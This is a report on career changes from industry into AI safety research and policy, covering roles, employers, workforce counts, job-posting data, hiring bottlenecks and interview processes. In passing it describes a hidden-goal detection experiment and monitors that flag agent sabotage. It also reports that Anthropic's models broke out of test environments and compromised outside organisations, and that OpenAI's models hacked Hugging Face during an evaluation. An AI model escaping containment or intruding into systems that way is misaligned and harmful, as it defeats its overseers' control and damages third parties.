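# Moving from an industry job into AI safety research or policy: the routes and the evidence on how people make the switch

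## AI safety work, its employers and the people leaving industry for it

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry about harms such as humans losing control of AI systems, people using AI to design biological weapons or run large cyberattacks, and a few people using it to take and keep extraordinary power. The work includes scientific research, engineering inside AI companies, law and public policy, and running the organisations involved.

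Until the early 2020s, AI safety was a tiny field, and many people joined it young. More recently, people have been trying to enter it mid-career from software, security, product management, consulting, law and government. An engineer with ten years at a large technology company may know how to do much of the work but know little about who does it, who funds it and what people in the field believe.

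### What the work consists of

*How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists paths that include technical research, governance and policy, security, hardware and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training other people). For someone coming from industry, sorting the jobs by their daily work is simpler.

Technical safety researchers look for ways to find out what AI models can do and how they will behave, and to make them behave as intended. Some devise methods, and research engineers, who often have no doctorate, build and run the experiments that test them. In one such experiment, a team trains a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, and a second team, which does not know the goal, tries to discover it with the methods being tested.

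Implementation work puts safety methods into a company's production systems. For example, researchers might show in the lab that a monitor (a second model that reads an AI agent's actions and flags suspicious ones) catches most sabotage attempts. An implementation engineer then connects the monitor to the company's live agents, keeps it from slowing them down, sets how suspicious an action must look before a person gets an alert, and fixes the setup when a new model breaks it. Much of this is ordinary software and security engineering, so it is the AI safety work closest to what many industry engineers already do.

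Policy work, or AI governance, deals with laws, standards, government capacity and company rules. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban companies from developing superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). Such a law needs a definition of "superintelligence" that a court can apply and a company cannot easily design around. Drafting that definition and persuading legislators to adopt it are both policy jobs. 80,000 Hours describes advocates as people who build trusted relationships with decision makers, support or oppose particular policies, organise grassroots movements or raise public awareness.

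Generalist work covers the operations, management, programmes and communications that keep the organisations running. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, drew more than 700 applications for its first cohort, according to Jacob in *Lateral Workshop applications*. Running the workshop involved reading those applications, arranging interviews, bringing in outside experts to help judge the answers, and enlarging the event when the applicants were better than expected.

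Some jobs fit none of these descriptions well. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a philanthropic funder to an AI company to help design the character of its model Claude and the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. The job involves some research and some rule-making, and the results are used directly in a commercial system.

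### The employers

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train the most capable models and employ safety teams to study and reduce the risks from them. Staff there can work on models that outsiders have not yet seen. Newton recounts that Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and believed that their colleagues there paid too little attention to safety. People disagree about whether those who care about safety should work at such companies at all. Bengio (2026) told them to leave in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*.

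Non-profit research groups do technical work outside the companies. METR, one of the best known, evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had hired METR to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments and compromised at least three outside organisations. Other groups are more specialised. On its job board, 80,000 Hours describes the AI Futures Project as a research group that forecasts the future of AI, and the Alignment Research Center as one that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests.

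Think tanks produce policy research and advice. They include the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and The Future Society, a non-profit with staff in Europe and the United States. Governments have also set up technical bodies. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and its researchers test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union has an AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the largest models. All three employ both scientists and policy officials.

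Universities have smaller groups, usually formed around one professor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the larger ones.

Funders employ grantmakers, who decide which of these other organisations get money. The most important funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The last group of employers is training programmes, which hire generalists and also prepare career changers for jobs elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, for example, runs courses. Paid placements are also becoming more common. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several recent ones for experienced professionals: a residency of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

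### How many people work in the field

During 2026, a figure of "1,100 to a few thousand" people circulated in the field. Both ends of that range come from *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article written for 80,000 Hours (Qureshi, 2026). Qureshi cited a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Qureshi thought the count was probably too low, because it included only organisations that openly describe their work as AI safety, and estimated the true number at "a few thousand" without giving a calculation.

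The head count, from September 2025, lists organisations with an estimate of each one's full-time-equivalent staff. It shows about 620 people at 68 active organisations doing technical work and 489 at 45 organisations doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. An estimate for 2022 by the same author was 400 in total. The field has grown since then, but part of the difference comes from the newer list being more complete.

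The individual entries are rough, with some too low and others too high. The list has 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre would have said about 18. It has 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question. Many Chinese groups are missing, and so are academics who do relevant work under another label.

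The largest gap may be inside the AI companies. The 2025 list puts Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together at about 105 safety staff, including both technical and governance roles. Six months later, Olson (2026) gave a much larger number in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Her tally, as relayed in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, was roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI.

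One weakness of Olson's tally is that nobody defined "working on safety". One company may count people who stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, while another may count only those who study loss of control. Even so, if her number is anywhere near right, the companies alone would add well over 200 people to the 1,100.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a similar answer when a reader asked him how many people work on these risks. Based on his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a skilled forecaster that were still unpublished.

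The best available estimate of the number of people working mainly on severe risks from AI is therefore in the low thousands. The 1,100 figure is better read as a minimum, and the upper end of the range rests on the judgement of well-placed people at a single organisation. None of these figures includes anyone who entered the field after spring 2026.

The field is small by any of these counts. Qureshi compares it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. The ordinary AI industry is far larger. CSET used a machine-learning classifier to identify postings for jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems, and found about 1.6 million in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026. Postings don't measure the number of workers directly, and one job can produce several, but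 no plausible correction would bring the two workforces close in size.

### Roots in effective altruism

Much of the field grew out of effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them concluded that advanced AI might end human civilisation and that almost nobody was working to prevent it. 80,000 Hours, a product of the movement, has argued since 2016 that AI could be catastrophic. The field and the movement once overlapped so much that in 2022 a commenter on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, treated everyone working on existential risk from AI as an effective altruist. The commenter estimated that there were up to about 10,000 engaged effective altruists, of whom one or two thousand concentrated on existential risk or the long-term future.

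A few philanthropic funders turned this community into a profession. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported a large share of the early organisations and shaped their ideas. Carlsmith joined in 2019 to work on what it called "worldview investigations", studies of the beliefs behind its choice of causes. An early summary of the hypotheses under study was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The resulting reports, on questions such as when transformative AI might arrive, became widely read in the field, so grantmakers, researchers and job applicants often started from the same premises and sometimes the same documents.

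This history still affects who gets hired. 80,000 Hours now acts as a headhunter as well as an adviser. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that it has a database of more than 16,000 candidates and ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026. It has helped place just over 40 people since 2025, so few people in the database have found a job through it. Applicants also need to know how people in the field think. Jacob, one of the Lateral Workshop's organisers, writes that he and his colleagues decided to interview nearly all the applicants who could state the field's priorities clearly, and that most of those who narrowly missed out had failed to grasp those priorities. He suspects that people pick this knowledge up by "diffusion", from sources such as the web forum LessWrong and the 80,000 Hours podcast.

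An organisation with ten staff and an unusual purpose has good reason to want colleagues who understand that purpose. But a community that hires this way can mistake familiarity for ability, and some of its own senior members have worried about its habits. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), common criticisms of the movement included that it was too insular, that it put people off with strange or extreme views, and that it had long neglected policy. The interviewer chose people partly for seniority and diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach, so the interviews don't show how widely these criticisms are shared.

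### Who is arriving, and why

Newcomers and insiders both give concern about the technology as their main motive. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving Anthropic for METR because of a belief that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that humanity may not survive AI systems smarter than any person. People who have worked further from AI, with ten or twenty years in technology, law or government, tend to add more personal reasons, such as having children or wanting to apply what they know about running large institutions to a problem that seems to need it.

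Other people have lost their jobs in layoffs. In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* listed Meta's plan to dismiss more than 15,000 employees, around a fifth of its staff, along with cuts of about 4,000 at the payments company Block, 1,600 at the software firm Atlassian and 16,000 at Amazon. *In the wake of layoffs, some tech workers are exploring new careers* (Nickelsburg, 2026), a report for American public radio, described some skilled workers taking lower-paid temporary jobs and others leaving technology altogether. Probably few of them were considering AI safety, but people in the field saw an opportunity. After Meta's cuts, a former Google employee publicly urged those who had lost their jobs to add AI safety to their search, alongside their other applications.

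On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used online repository of AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. Coxon's post received 159 million views, according to Newton.

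Others had left AI companies with similar warnings. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time, important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew further when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown.

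Nobody knows how many career changes this attention has caused, but experienced professionals were already interested before Coxon resigned. By then, the Lateral Workshop had received its 700 applications and turned most of them down.

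## What employers say they lack, and what they advertise

In the summer of 2026 METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, but could not find enough people to hire. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but was held back by a shortage of suitable people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) reported the interview in Chinese. Yet the organisers of the Lateral Workshop rejected most of their 700 applicants. A field can have far too many applicants and still be short of suitable people if most of the applicants are unsuitable.

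Researchers can find out which workers employers lack by reading job adverts or asking managers. An advert is good evidence that an employer was ready to pay for someone, but it doesn't show how hard the job was to fill. Managers know this, but they can also wish for people they will never hire.

### Three years of job postings

The largest set of adverts comes from the 80,000 Hours job board, which carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. An analyst on a fellowship for fieldbuilders obtained the data and counted the tags, which show the skills that matter most in each job. Each posting has one or more tags, so the shares of postings with each tag can add up to more than 100%.

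| Postings | Number | Most common skill tags |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | Research 43%, policy 24.4%, software engineering 20.7% |
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
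| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |
| Leadership roles, all employers | 349 | Management 52.4%, operations 35.5%, policy 33.8% |

Research was the most common tag. Nearly half of the postings tagged with software engineering also had the research tag, as did nearly half of those tagged with policy.

The AI companies in the table are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Information security, which means protecting their systems, data and models from theft and intrusion, made up a larger share of their postings than research did. This is probably the most useful finding in the dataset for a security engineer at a bank or a cloud provider. Anthropic placed 253 of the 645 postings, but its share for security, 45.5%, was similar to the others'. However, 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that its staff think could do a lot of good, so the 48.7%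 share for security reflects their view that security matters as well as the companies' demand for security staff.

Most government postings for software engineers came from one employer, Britain's AI Security Institute. It placed 215 of the 386 public-sector postings, and a third of its postings had the software engineering tag. At all other public institutions, 11.7% of postings had the tag, or 20 in three years.

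The analyst identified leadership roles by searching job titles for words such as "chief", "head", "director" and "founder". Only 8.6% of these roles had the research tag, and 2.9% had the software engineering tag. They may still require technical knowledge, because the tags record only the main skills. The director of a research group, for example, may well need to follow the research. The search terms also leave out "lead", a common title for people who run research teams.

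Some gaps in the data can't be measured. Employers fill many jobs in closed rounds without advertising them, and the analyst expects senior jobs to be missing most often. Some employers may advertise one job twice, and others use one advert to hire several people. Advert counts also measure demand, not shortage. Legal and finance skills each appeared in about 1.2% of postings, so few of these jobs exist, but an organisation with one vacancy for a lawyer may still search for a year.

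The skill tags leave out seniority. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026), which has no named author, covers it for a much smaller set of adverts, all 69 jobs open on 17 June 2026 in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Explicitly senior titles, such as director, principal or chief of staff, made up 46% of the jobs. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word like "junior" or "fellow" or that the employer asked for two years' experience or less. Eleven adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

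The sample is small, covering eight organisations on one day, and most of the other job titles didn't indicate seniority. But the jobs came directly from the employers, so the result can't be due to what a job board's staff chose to list. The author also checked Anthropic's public job list, where most jobs are unrelated to safety, and found almost the same share of early-career jobs.

### What managers say they cannot find

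In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. These leaders had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know about AI, and good chiefs of staff (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). A chief of staff needs an unusual mix of skills to help the head of an organisation build and run it.

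Several respondents also thought that one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship on AI safety, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. The adverts of June 2026 asked for more. Employers may ask for more than they would accept, or requirements may have risen since the survey. Barnes was writing for a newsletter read by job hunters and gave no percentages, so any item on the list may come from twenty respondents or from three.

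For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers most wanted people who could lead work without supervision and who cared about AI risk. In engineering, this might be someone who has shipped good code at a large technology company or a fast-moving start-up, can turn vague requirements into a working system, and can help a junior colleague fix a difficult bug. In policy, it might be someone who has worked directly with government and can turn technical research into a clear memo.

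These managers did not insist on a background in AI safety, since few people have five years of it. They accepted a strong record on similar work elsewhere if the candidate also had mission alignment, meaning commitment to the employer's goal of reducing AI risk. They cared about commitment partly because their organisations, which had fewer than 50 staff, could not match the salaries of large technology companies. METR's top salary therefore looks unusual.

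BlueDot concludes that capable outsiders mainly lack context, and recommends its own free 30-hour course as the first step. Because BlueDot teaches that context, it has an incentive to reach this conclusion. The demand for people who can work independently is better supported, because it also came up in interviews by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

MATS has interviewed employers twice. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders, funders and others. They sorted researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; "Connectors", who come up with new ideas that link theory and experiment; and "Amplifiers", who can follow the research but are best at managing people and projects or at communicating.

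Safety teams at frontier AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first, and the need seemed to become strong at around 20 staff. Few employers wanted Connectors, since a small organisation usually forms around one founder's ideas and needs people to carry them out. A reader of the report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, so the interviews could not measure the need for people who would start something new.

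In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Its summary reports impressions without counts and covers policy in less detail than technical work. Employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. The skill they found most important and hardest to teach was "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question, size the project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. Technical candidates also struggled to navigate large production codebases. In policy, the main gap was direct experience of government.

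Another reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up. The later report's author had not checked formally but thought the three types still made sense, though the emphasis was shifting. Companies now also wanted Iterators to have exceptional research taste, because they expected AI to take over much of the rest of the job.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) agrees with much of this. It lists research managers, founders, communicators and executives who have run teams of 30 or more among the people the field lacks. But it draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS who also helped to shape both MATS reports, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than an independent source's would be.

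*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people had published on the subject in the three years to April 2026, also warns that most of its sections rely on Kidd and MATS. Its author, who had also counted the job board's tags, found several sources that supported a shortage of senior researchers and research managers, but almost no current public information about policy organisations' hiring needs. People in the field often complain that it has too few founders, but the author found only anecdotal evidence for this, and no organisation that supports new founders had published figures on how many good ones it sees.

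80,000 Hours ran many searches for employers but made few placements, which suggests that stated needs also do not always lead to hires. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and 7 leaders and recruitment specialists, describes a field that had called for outsiders for at least a year before they arrived. None of the employer studies tracked whom organisations hired after reporting a shortage.

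### Why a field short of people rejects most applicants

MATS Research gives the most developed explanation. New researchers need someone experienced to help them choose problems, notice mistakes and decide when to give up on an approach. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so an organisation with money and good junior applicants can still be unable to use them if its senior staff have no time left. It looks instead for the few people who need little supervision.

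Suppose a research organisation has money for 24 researchers. It employs 4 seniors, who can each supervise 3 juniors properly, and it already has 12 juniors. It advertises the remaining 8 posts and gets 400 applications. Of the applicants, 60 would do good work under supervision and 2 could work independently from the start. The organisation hires the 2 and rejects the other 398, including the 60 it would have liked to hire but cannot supervise. Six posts stay empty, and the director truthfully tells an interviewer that the organisation cannot find people.

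In general, let S be the number of seniors, k the number of juniors each can supervise, and B the number of posts in the budget. The organisation can employ no more people than the smaller of B and S(1 + k). At the start, S(1 + k) is 4 × 4 = 16, below the budget of 24, so neither more money nor more promising juniors would help. Once the 2 new seniors begin to supervise, S(1 + k) rises to 6 × 4 = 24, and the organisation can fill its last 6 posts with juniors, leaving 54 of the 60 capable juniors without a post there.

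The value of k is uncertain and probably differs between research mentoring and ordinary management. In a comment on the 2024 report, one of its authors estimated that a manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. The same author considered a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organisation could not otherwise have hired those employees. Some interviewees had asked for 50 more Iterators and 10 Amplifiers to manage them, or five Iterators per Amplifier. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, added that managers were the team's most important hires at the time. The team was finding the job hard to fill and expected a lack of managers to limit its growth.

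Training programmes keep adding to the supply of juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The whole field probably employs only a few thousand people, so one year's fellows could equal a large share of the existing workforce. This also helps explain why employers rely so much on references from people they trust, since a bad hire uses up supervision that they cannot replace.

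A lack of supervisors does not explain everything. MATS Research found that some larger organisations had senior staff with time to supervise but could not hire because of limits on the number of posts a team may fill. According to the review, many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for. Either few applicants meet their standards, or their selection misses people who would do well. Nearly all the evidence also comes from employers, who may find it easier to say that they lack supervisors than that they are cautious about newcomers.

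Generalist jobs have a similar problem with a different cause. They often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable, though the review's evidence for this is anecdotal. People from outside the field can usually fill finance and legal posts, but a programme manager normally has to know the field, and a head of operations needs both that knowledge and years of experience. Most candidates for head of operations are short of either experience or commitment. A vacancy at this level can prevent an organisation from growing, because someone has to run recruitment, payroll and contracts for each new researcher.

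Funders are short of people too. The review cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers working on AI safety worldwide, who together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some say they pass up promising grants because they lack time. Their teams have been growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, for example, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. The review's author guesses that a team growing much faster than that would lose quality, but no funder has said so.

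New laws could increase competition for experienced people, because legislators increasingly want independent auditors to check AI companies. In mid-November, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reported that Illinois had passed an auditing law in July and that Massachusetts was considering a stricter one, which would require a compliance audit every year and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and internal governance questions such audits raise. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs auditing standards, thought a strong, concerted effort could solve the staffing problem. Both have a professional interest in training auditors or setting standards for them, and much of the demand depends on bills that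 may not pass.

### How AI is changing the demand for junior and senior staff

The interviews of late 2025 suggested that AI was making employers more selective. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS Research that their ways of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards AI agents that build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than juniors did, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the agent's output and built up tangled code that somebody had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

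Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expected the change to come sooner. Writing in March with evidence from inside Britain's AI Security Institute, Africa divided research into four kinds of work:

- Carrying out a specified task, such as running a known test on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work, such as designing a test for a new ability.
- Turning a vague worry into a precise question, for example by defining "deceptive" well enough that a test for it measures the right thing.
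- Judging which research directions deserve effort at all.

Africa thought that AI would do nearly all of the specified tasks within 6 to 12 months, and recommended that employers and funders stop hiring mainly for those tasks. Africa expected that humans would still have to define the questions and choose between directions for at least 18 months. If experiments become easy to run and good questions stay scarce, people who can tell which experiments are worth running become more valuable. Africa was less sure about whom to hire as a result, and had "low confidence" in the suggestion to recruit many people with good research taste.

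The forecast rested partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. In March the figure for the best models was about 14.5 hours, though Africa noted that this might be an overestimate. Africa's middle projection had the figure doubling every 129 days, at which rate models would be able to complete tasks of about a week by mid-2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

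Individual researchers already work this way. In *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a safety researcher describes keeping a list of tasks ready for AI agents and running them whenever the account has unused capacity. The researcher finds the agents especially useful for carrying out highly technical work, and some of their findings went into published papers. A few years ago, a junior research engineer would have done much of this. That helps explain why an employer might hesitate to hire someone to run experiments that others have specified, although one enthusiast's habits don't establish what employers will do.

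It is harder to tell whether AI has already reduced the number of junior jobs in this field. Very few of the jobs advertised in June 2026 were early-career posts, which would be expected if it had. But a shortage of supervisors would produce the same pattern, and there is no earlier count made in the same way to compare with. The two causes may also reinforce each other, because a senior researcher who can have an AI agent do a task overnight has less reason to spend months training a person to do it.

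### Whether experience in industry is worth more

For some kinds of experience, the answer is probably yes. A software engineer who has reviewed other people's designs for ten years has practised many of the skills people need to use the agents. 80,000 Hours argued in January that organisations would rely more on experienced managers as they handed work to AI, because someone has to check the output, train colleagues to use the tools and coordinate teams of people and machines. Africa likewise suggested that employers consider people who have thought hard about organising groups of humans to do good work.

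Some employers and programmes have funded placements in line with this view. For example, cleverhack's list includes paid placements for established technical leaders and senior security professionals, for whom a conventional junior fellowship would be a poor fit.

Experience mainly in writing code to a specification is losing value for the same reason that junior posts are. A long career in industry doesn't necessarily teach research taste either. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought an Iterator hired from outside the field could need six or more months of further study. They thought it nearly impossible to hire a Connector from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety mostly by doing it. They were more hopeful about Amplifiers, whom organisations often hired successfully with little background in the field. Later evidence on heads of operations is less encouraging, perhaps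 because those jobs are more senior.

Some employers prefer young candidates. A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that it is usually better to hire a committed young person and let them learn than to bring in an experienced outsider, because commitment and initiative do not come with age. The review notes that this grantmaker also started young. Still, funders have hired this way, and at least one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving took the job as a first full-time post in AI safety after graduate school.

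Senior engineers may not keep their advantage over juniors either. MATS collected its evidence in late 2025, and in Africa's middle projection, the length of task that models can handle grows about sevenfold in a year. If agents learn to notice their own bad designs, an engineer's ten years of experience in spotting them will be worth less. Demand for security specialists is uncertain for a similar reason. The review called for more training in AI security but said the training's value would depend on how good AI models become at security work.

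The value of experience also depends on how much time the field has left to act. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that AI may surpass humans by early 2028 unless someone slows it down, so the most useful work is whatever pays off within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends that outside technical organisations measure how fast AI is automating AI research and investigate incidents, and that people without technical skills persuade AI companies or the Californian government to slow development. Jurkovic works at METR, which does the recommended kind of measurement, and other people in the field expect to have longer. But an employer who accepted this timetable would have little use for a junior who needs two years of training, and would rather hire an engineer, manager or lobbyist who could start next month.

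## How employers choose among applicants from outside the field

An employer may take two months or more to choose an engineer, even when it wants one next month. In July 2026 the safety team at Google DeepMind described its hiring in unusual detail, enough to follow an application from start to finish.

### From application to offer at Google DeepMind

*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised jobs for researchers and engineers, mainly in London and San Francisco, on a team that works on reducing existential risks from AI. Applicants send a CV through an online form, and Farquhar and Shah strongly encourage them to add a note with one paragraph on why they would be good at the job and one on why they want it. A person reads every note and prefers blunt sentences or bullet points to corporate language.

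For an outsider, the paragraph on motives matters most. A CV rarely shows whether someone cares about extreme risks from AI, so Farquhar and Shah ask applicants who have never worked on these risks to explain why they want to change direction. An engineer who has spent eight years catching fraud at a bank could explain in the note that similar methods help to catch an AI agent misusing its access to a company's systems. The engineer could then say what persuaded them that such agents might become dangerous enough to justify leaving the bank.

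After reading the CVs and notes, the team invites some applicants to a short screening interview. Practice is meant to make little difference, so the team leaves out coding puzzles like those on LeetCode, which many software engineers rehearse for weeks before applying to a large technology company.

A "fairly small number" of people then have about four more interviews, held remotely and on a range of topics. They may use AI coding agents freely in the engineering interviews. Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail, because the team mainly wants to know how productive someone will be with good agents. An engineer whose employer forbids these tools would therefore need to practise with them elsewhere before applying.

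The few who pass this stage have team-matching interviews, which companies generally use to find the group that best fits each candidate. The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months, though the team is trying to shorten it.

Farquhar and Shah look for initiative, teamwork and mission alignment. They use "mission alignment" to mean accepting that AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. Team members disagree about the details and the best plan. Some of the jobs depend more on engineering, so not everyone needs research experience.

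A candidate can share these beliefs and still be a poor fit. The Google DeepMind team prefers producing evidence to advocating, and it focuses on future systems much more capable than today's. Farquhar and Shah described this approach partly to attract people who like it. Someone who mainly wants to campaign against AI companies would probably do better elsewhere. The team still tries to hire excellent people and then adapt its work to them, but it can do this less freely than it once could because it has taken on more continuing responsibilities.

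Farquhar and Shah give no figures for how many people apply or get through each stage, so an applicant can't work out the odds.

### Work tests, and whether candidates may use AI

Many employers want to see a sample of an applicant's work before they decide. METR uses some combination of a coding screen, take-home tasks, interviews and an in-person trial. Britain's AI Security Institute lists its hiring stages in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, and the Centre for the Governance of AI lists its own in *Hiring Associate*, an advert for a junior recruiter.

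| Employer | Application | Tests | Interviews and last steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind safety team | CV and two-paragraph note | Engineering interviews with coding agents allowed | Short interview, about four more, team matching |
| METR | Application form | Coding screen, take-home tasks | Technical and behavioural interviews, in-person trial |
| AISI, technical jobs | CV and short statement | One or two, such as a take-home coding task | Two to four interviews, one of them with leadership |
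| AISI, other jobs | CV | Sometimes a presentation or take-home task | Two to four interviews, one of them with leadership |
| GovAI, junior recruiter | CV and a few short questions | Paid remote task | Interview, reference checks |

The most important quality for the GovAI job, according to GovAI, is unusual care with repetitive detail. An interview would hardly show this, so a work test might give candidates a messy spreadsheet of applicants and ask them to find everyone who never got a reply. One puzzle in the advert is how to pick the best 30 people from 15,000 applications, or one in 500.

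Employers learn more from longer tests, but these are harder for people who already have jobs. An older advert from METR offered pay for any task expected to take two hours or more, and described a hiring process that ended with a trial, usually lasting a few weeks. An engineer with a job may have to use up a year's holiday or resign to do such a trial. Some of the employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 wanted more trials of about four weeks. They thought these would let them assess four or five times as many people as longer placements do, although participants would produce less research.

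AI has made take-home tests less reliable. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that more than 1,000 Anthropic candidates have completed a test in which they speed up code for a simulated AI chip, and that dozens of them now work there. Anthropic's own models then began to beat the applicants. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human scores within the two-hour limit, and that Anthropic had to revise the test three times. The latest version has odd constraints borrowed from programming puzzles. These candidates were applying for jobs making models run faster rather than for safety work, but any employer that sends out coding tasks has the same problem.

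Employers differ on whether applicants may use AI. At DeepMind, an engineer could fail for not using an agent. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) lets applicants polish a CV with AI after writing the first draft themselves, but bars AI from take-home tests and live interviews unless the company says otherwise. Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Fortune (2025) reported that in May of that year the company had barred applicants from using AI assistants to prepare, and that it had dropped the ban by July.

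### Why a reference counts for more than a CV

Employers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person themselves, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They learned more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. An employer short of supervisors needs to know how much help an applicant had with past work, which a CV doesn't show. A supervisor knows who chose the research question, who noticed that an experiment was broken and who needed daily instructions, none of which is clear from a paper with six authors.

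The employer also has to know how to interpret the supervisor's praise. One complaint in the MATS interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant", which makes such letters nearly useless for choosing between students. Praise is more informative when a known safety researcher who has supervised fifteen people calls an applicant the most independent of them, because the employer can compare the applicant with the others, three of whom it may have hired.

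Career changers often have excellent references from people unknown in the field. A director at a bank may have watched an engineer work for eight years and judged their ability accurately, but a research group can't tell whether that director is hard to impress. This is one reason experienced people take fellowships, where a mentor known in the field sees their work.

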